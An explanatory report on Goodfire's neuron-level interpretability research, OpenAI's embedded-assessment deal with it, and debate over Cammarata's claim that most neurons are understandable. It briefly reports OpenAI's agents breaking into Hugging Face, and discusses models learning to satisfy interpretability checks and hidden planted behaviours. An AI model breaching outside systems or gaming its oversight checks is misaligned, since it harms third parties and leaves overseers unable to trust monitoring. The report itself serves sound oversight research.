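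Training a model on its internal signals also conflicts with the plans of one of Goodfire's investors. Amodei had proposed using interpretability as an independent check on a finished model, much as a teacher uses an exam. Training on the same signals may make that check worthless. McGrath acknowledged this problem and suggested training with one set of techniques and testing with another. This works only if a model that learns to satisfy the first set does not also learn to satisfy the second.

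### The OpenAI agreement and the reported offer

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced agreements with Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. OpenAI was under pressure after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Goodfire's researchers will work inside OpenAI and analyse its models' activations during training, looking for known risks and unexpected behaviour. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that the main audience for their work is OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will also publish findings.

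That makes Goodfire's role closer to a consultant's than an auditor's. The newsletter thezvi said it looked a lot like contract work and welcomed the extra help. It is unclear whether OpenAI is paying for the work. Critics were more concerned about access to the company as a whole. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors had very narrow scopes and could not read internal messages. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships.

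The agreement gives Goodfire a chance to test its methods on some of the largest models in the world. The findings would be most informative if they included problems that OpenAI's usual monitoring had missed, along with the number of false alarms. The agreement shows that OpenAI thinks the tools are worth trying, but no results from it had been published when it was announced.

On the same day, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI's leaders, including Altman, had spoken to Goodfire several times during the summer while their staff tried to understand the security breaches. According to IT之家's account of the report, unnamed sources said that a senior OpenAI executive had proposed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, or working with it another way. The companies did not agree on a sale. Goodfire's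 managers reportedly thought it could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several AI developers.

If the report is accurate, the proposed price was more than four times Goodfire's valuation nine months earlier. Neither number measures how well the science works. An investor who thinks Goodfire has a 10 per cent chance of being worth $15 billion, and will otherwise be worth nothing, would calculate an expected value of $1.5 billion before discounting for the years of waiting. That investor could sensibly accept a valuation of $1.25 billion while believing that the company will probably fail. A buyer in OpenAI's position would have had other reasons to pay, such as hiring a scarce group of researchers quickly or keeping them from a competitor. The price could therefore have risen fourfold without any new evidence about the biomarkers or the hallucinations.

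Research may still have influenced the talks. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Cammarata's essay claiming that most neurons in large language models are understandable had a mixed reception, which thezvi described in *I Can See Everything*.

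## Neuron-by-neuron explanation, from a weak result in 2023 to a strong claim in 2026

Companies trained large dictionaries of latents because individual neurons looked too tangled to explain. Part of the evidence came from OpenAI in May 2023, when a team tried to use GPT-4 to explain every neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller language model, and mostly failed. Nick Cammarata, who had the initial idea for the project, was at Goodfire by October 2026, when he argued that the field had misread its evidence and that most neurons are understandable. If he is right, researchers could often skip the expensive step of training a dictionary.

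### GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) developed a way to score explanations of individual neurons. GPT-4 proposes a short explanation of a neuron, such as "movies, characters, and entertainment". A model then predicts the neuron's activations from only the explanation and the text, and the score measures how well the predictions match the real activations. Cunningham and colleagues applied this kind of scoring to sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents later that year.

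Suppose a neuron has activations of 0, 8, 0 and 2 on the words "the film was dull". From the explanation "films", the model predicts 0, 10, 0 and 0, which have a correlation of about 0.97 with the real activations. If the neuron also has an activation of 9 on "eggs" in "add two eggs now", which the explanation doesn't cover, the correlation over all eight words falls to about 0.59. A low score can therefore mean either that a neuron has several meanings or that GPT-4 wrote a bad explanation of a simple neuron, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

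Most scores were low. By the project's most generous measure, about 5,200 of the 307,200 neurons (1.7 per cent) were interpretable. GPT-4 explained neurons less well than people did. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI*, the method also worked less well on larger models, perhaps because neurons in later layers are harder to explain. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether neurons responded to all and only the texts that fitted their explanations, and whether they had the causal role the explanations implied. It found problems with even the most confident explanations.

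OpenAI presented the weak result as one that could be improved. Its announcement reported that scores rose when GPT-4 looked for counterexamples and revised its explanations, when a more capable model wrote them, and when the researchers trained the model under study with a different activation function. It released all the explanations and the code so that others could improve the method.

Many researchers nevertheless turned away from neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, list the poor fit of these explanations among the observations that led them to do so. Neurons also did poorly in Anthropic's blind ratings a few months after the 2023 result, with a median score of 0 out of 14. Superposition could explain this, since no short description can fit a neuron that serves several unrelated features. In June 2024, OpenAI announced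 its SAE for GPT-4 in *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4*. Leo Gao had worked on both the SAE and the neuron explanations, but OpenAI does not appear to have said that the earlier project led to the later one.

The 2023 result was weak evidence about neurons themselves, because the share that counts as interpretable depends heavily on the test. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* summarises earlier research at Anthropic in which people could quickly find a clear hypothesis for 35 per cent of the neurons in an ordinary language model, and for 60 per cent in a model with a different activation function. These models were different from the one studied in 2023, and a quick hypothesis is much easier to find than an explanation that predicts activations, but 35 per cent would have made neurons look far more promising than 1.7 per cent did.

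### The cat-and-car neuron

Cammarata published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* on 15 October 2026 and labelled it a working hypothesis. It begins with the image model that he and Chris Olah had studied years earlier. One of the model's neurons, 4e:55, responded to cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and became a standard example of a polysemantic neuron. Cammarata now thinks it detects a pointed, V-shaped outline. It also responds to foxes' faces, V-shaped flames, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. Round shapes suppress it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that a dobermann's face and a snail's shell do not activate it.

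He also withdrew the example that had introduced superposition in 2020, in which a car feature seemed to be spread across several neurons that mainly detected dogs. He and Olah had assumed that later neurons recovered the car from this combination. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads the combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit of the same kind.

His alternative is recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts with one meaning and develops related meanings from it during training. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think its meanings were unrelated. Superposition, by contrast, would put unrelated features together. The difference matters for research budgets because researchers can study a neuron directly and work out the connection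 if training groups meanings by similarity, but if the grouping is arbitrary, they first have to separate the features, which is what SAEs are for.

Cammarata's retrained image models are a better test of this idea than any single neuron. The last layer of the original InceptionV1 had almost no interpretable neurons. He changed the architecture but kept the model's size and training data the same, and reports that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. He found that small models learned broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while large ones had separate neurons for particular cars, even though a shortage of neurons should encourage superposition. He judged which neurons were interpretable himself, and his results concern only image models.

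### What a neuron pole is

For language models, Cammarata's headline figure counts neuron poles. Many current models compute a neuron's activation *a* by multiplying two numbers:

*a* = SiLU(*g* · *x*) × (*u* · *x*)

Here *x* is the list of numbers entering the MLP, *g* and *u* are lists of learned weights, and the dot again stands for the sum of the entry-by-entry products. The SiLU function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative numbers close to zero, so the first factor works as a gate. If *g* · *x* is 3 and *u* · *x* is 2, the activation is about 5.7. If *u* · *x* is −2 instead, the activation is about −5.7. The neuron then adds *a* times a fixed direction to the residual stream, so positive and negative activations push it in opposite directions. Each sign of a neuron's activation is called a pole, so most of these neurons have two poles.

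In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model, Cammarata and his colleagues estimated that about 90 per cent of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent had two related jobs, and the team did not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. Cammarata said the results were similar in models with up to trillions of parameters. Counting poles gives a higher figure than counting neurons would, because a neuron whose two poles do unrelated jobs can count as two successes. If 90 per cent of poles had one main job and a neuron's two poles were independent, only 81 per cent of neurons would have two such poles.

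The closest comparison with 2023 uses the same model, GPT-2 XL. Using modern AI tools, Cammarata estimated that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. Sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, so it cannot explain much of the gap between 1.7 and 70 per cent. A change in the standard can explain much of it, because the earlier figure came from scoring explanations on how well they predicted activations, while the new one counts neurons with one main meaning. thezvi made a similar point about the jump from 1.7 to 90 per cent, which also involves a change of model.

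Cammarata acknowledged how much his figures depend on definitions. When he counted only strong activations in the sets he had examined most closely, about 97 per cent of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, but those sets were relatively small samples. Weaker activations reflect looser associations. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He did not think a single score was very important, but kept one in the essay because early reviewers wanted at least a rough number.

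### The objections

Some of the most enthusiastic readers worked at OpenAI. One said people might remember the essay as "a major moment in scientific history". Another, Dean Ball, was similarly excited, although he wrote in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* that Cammarata might well be wrong, or right about the finding and wrong about what it meant. Interpretability researchers, including Gao, were generally less enthusiastic.

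Neel Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He thought Cammarata's standard for a single meaning was too loose, and several of the essay's examples looked polysemantic to him. *NeuronScope* (2026) illustrates how much the standard matters. Its automated method breaks a neuron's behaviour into small conditions and groups similar ones. Without its refinement step, the method found an average of about five meanings per neuron in one layer of Llama 3.1. A looser grouping might have counted some of those five as offshoots of a main meaning.

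Cammarata answers that the count matters less than why things share a neuron. That is reasonable for deciding between superposition and recursive generalisation, but less helpful to an auditor, who needs to know what a neuron is doing on a particular input and may find two loosely related meanings as confusing as two unrelated ones.

A broad enough description can also make almost any mixture look coherent. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata told *MIT Technology Review* that he noticed the V shape in about five seconds, after thousands of hours with the model. The pattern may have been obvious all along, but people also readily find themes in the examples that activate arbitrary directions. The rounded shapes that don't activate the neuron are some protection against this, because the explanation would have been wrong if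 they had activated it. On 30 October, Cammarata revised the essay to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common. It is therefore still uncertain how far the outline alone explains the neuron's activations.

He had a more convincing case in a frontier language model, where a neuron responded to "pr" but also to encoded web addresses and some Bengali. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, but when he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" there too. The explanation was one he could test, and it could easily have failed.

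Nanda's other concern was that researchers may understand each neuron and still miss what several do together. A neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to seize power when it is active together with a neuron for socks. A 2024 study of InceptionV1 supports the general point, since it found curve detectors that no single neuron represented. Cammarata expects understanding to compound, because each explained neuron limits what its neighbours can plausibly be doing. He suggests that explaining a whole network may be easier than explaining only the parts that matter most. He called the idea that neuron-by-neuron explanation might be most of what interpretability needs "highly speculative", and a list of mostly correct descriptions would not establish it.

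### The technical paper

The promised companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 November. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts, called experts, for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by 2.9 per cent. Most of a neuron's influence came from its strongest activations, roughly the top and bottom 3 per cent.

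The paper also partly answers the complaint about loose standards. Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons activate a given neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped these small circuits into "modes". Two passages about different subjects can belong to the same mode if the neuron has the same function in both. Most neurons had a single mode or one that was far more important than the others. One neuron's main mode concerned Colorado, and a rare second mode concerned tornadoes. The researchers accepted that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. They used random directions as a baseline, a type of comparison that had raised doubts about SAEs.

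AI agents then wrote descriptions of the neurons, and another model used the descriptions to predict when each neuron would be active. It was right 95 per cent of the time when distinguishing passages that activated a neuron from random text. The same accuracy would be less useful in a search for rare events. Suppose the model is equally accurate on both kinds of passage and a neuron is active in one passage in 1,000. In 100,000 passages, the model would correctly flag about 95 and wrongly flag nearly 5,000.

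A harder test replaced only a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description. This reversed 73 per cent of the damage caused by removing the neuron, counting only the damage the researchers thought they could reverse. The agents also wrote passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of text. Both results are much stronger evidence than a plausible label, but they don't confirm the essay's headline figures of 70 and 90 per cent, which come from two other models.

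### Tests by other researchers

Earlier work also supports Goodfire's case for neurons. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE latents do. They used these neurons to trace circuits without training a dictionary.

Jasmine Shone, who took part in Anthropic's fellowship programme, and Lisa Dunlap of Anthropic studied what neurons add to a model's output, not only what activates them. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. One neuron in Llama 3.1 promoted the name "John" both in prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in prompts about the writer of the fourth Gospel. These inputs look unrelated, but the neuron had the same effect in both cases, and an automated description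 of when it activates did not mention "John". The finding supports Cammarata's view that apparent mixtures can have a simple explanation, but it does not replicate his estimate, because the study measured something different.

Their second article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), is more useful to funders because it covers practical tasks. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They therefore share the SAE's weakness as a detector, but they need no dictionary or labels. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as trained methods, and neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in models that had received further training.

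inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated Goodfire's sparsity test on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. The test measured how many neurons each model needed per token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, well above the 7.8 per cent in Goodfire's experiment. The number of neurons also rose about twentyfold. Larger models therefore look cleaner by percentage, but anyone who wants to explain a single prediction has more neurons to account for.

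By the end of November, no funder or AI company appeared to have announced a larger budget because of the essay. OpenAI's talks with Goodfire took place in the summer, before the essay came out.

### Controls to run before a large investment

The most obvious check is to score the new descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons by the 2023 method. This would take little work because OpenAI released the original explanations and scoring code, and it would show how much of the rise from 1.7 to 70 per cent comes from better explanations and how much from a more generous definition. People with no stake in the result should also judge the neurons, using a definition of "one main meaning" that the researchers fix in advance.

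Researchers should test those judges on cases where they ought to find no single meaning. They could combine the examples that most strongly activate two unrelated neurons and present them as if they came from one. If judges often find a single meaning in these artificial neurons, the same judgement about a real neuron is weak evidence. Researchers could also use neurons from an untrained copy of the model to estimate how often people and AI agents find meaning that training didn't put there.

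In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), testingthewaters argues that how interpretable a neuron seems depends on the prompts researchers try, whereas much of the worry about AI safety concerns situations nobody has tried. Researchers should therefore test descriptions on text from new languages, subjects and attempted jailbreaks, including text that activates the neuron only weakly. Even then, if 2 to 4 per cent of poles remained unexplained, that would be 40,000 to 80,000 poles in a model with a million neurons and two poles each.

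None of these checks addresses Nanda's worry about combinations. Researchers could test it by repeating Anthropic's hidden-objective experiment with several planted behaviours, giving some teams neuron descriptions and others SAEs, probes or only the models' answers. Some of the behaviours should depend on several neurons whose individual descriptions look harmless. Because neurons can be described without first training a dictionary, researchers could run this trial on open models before anyone pays to describe every neuron in a frontier system.
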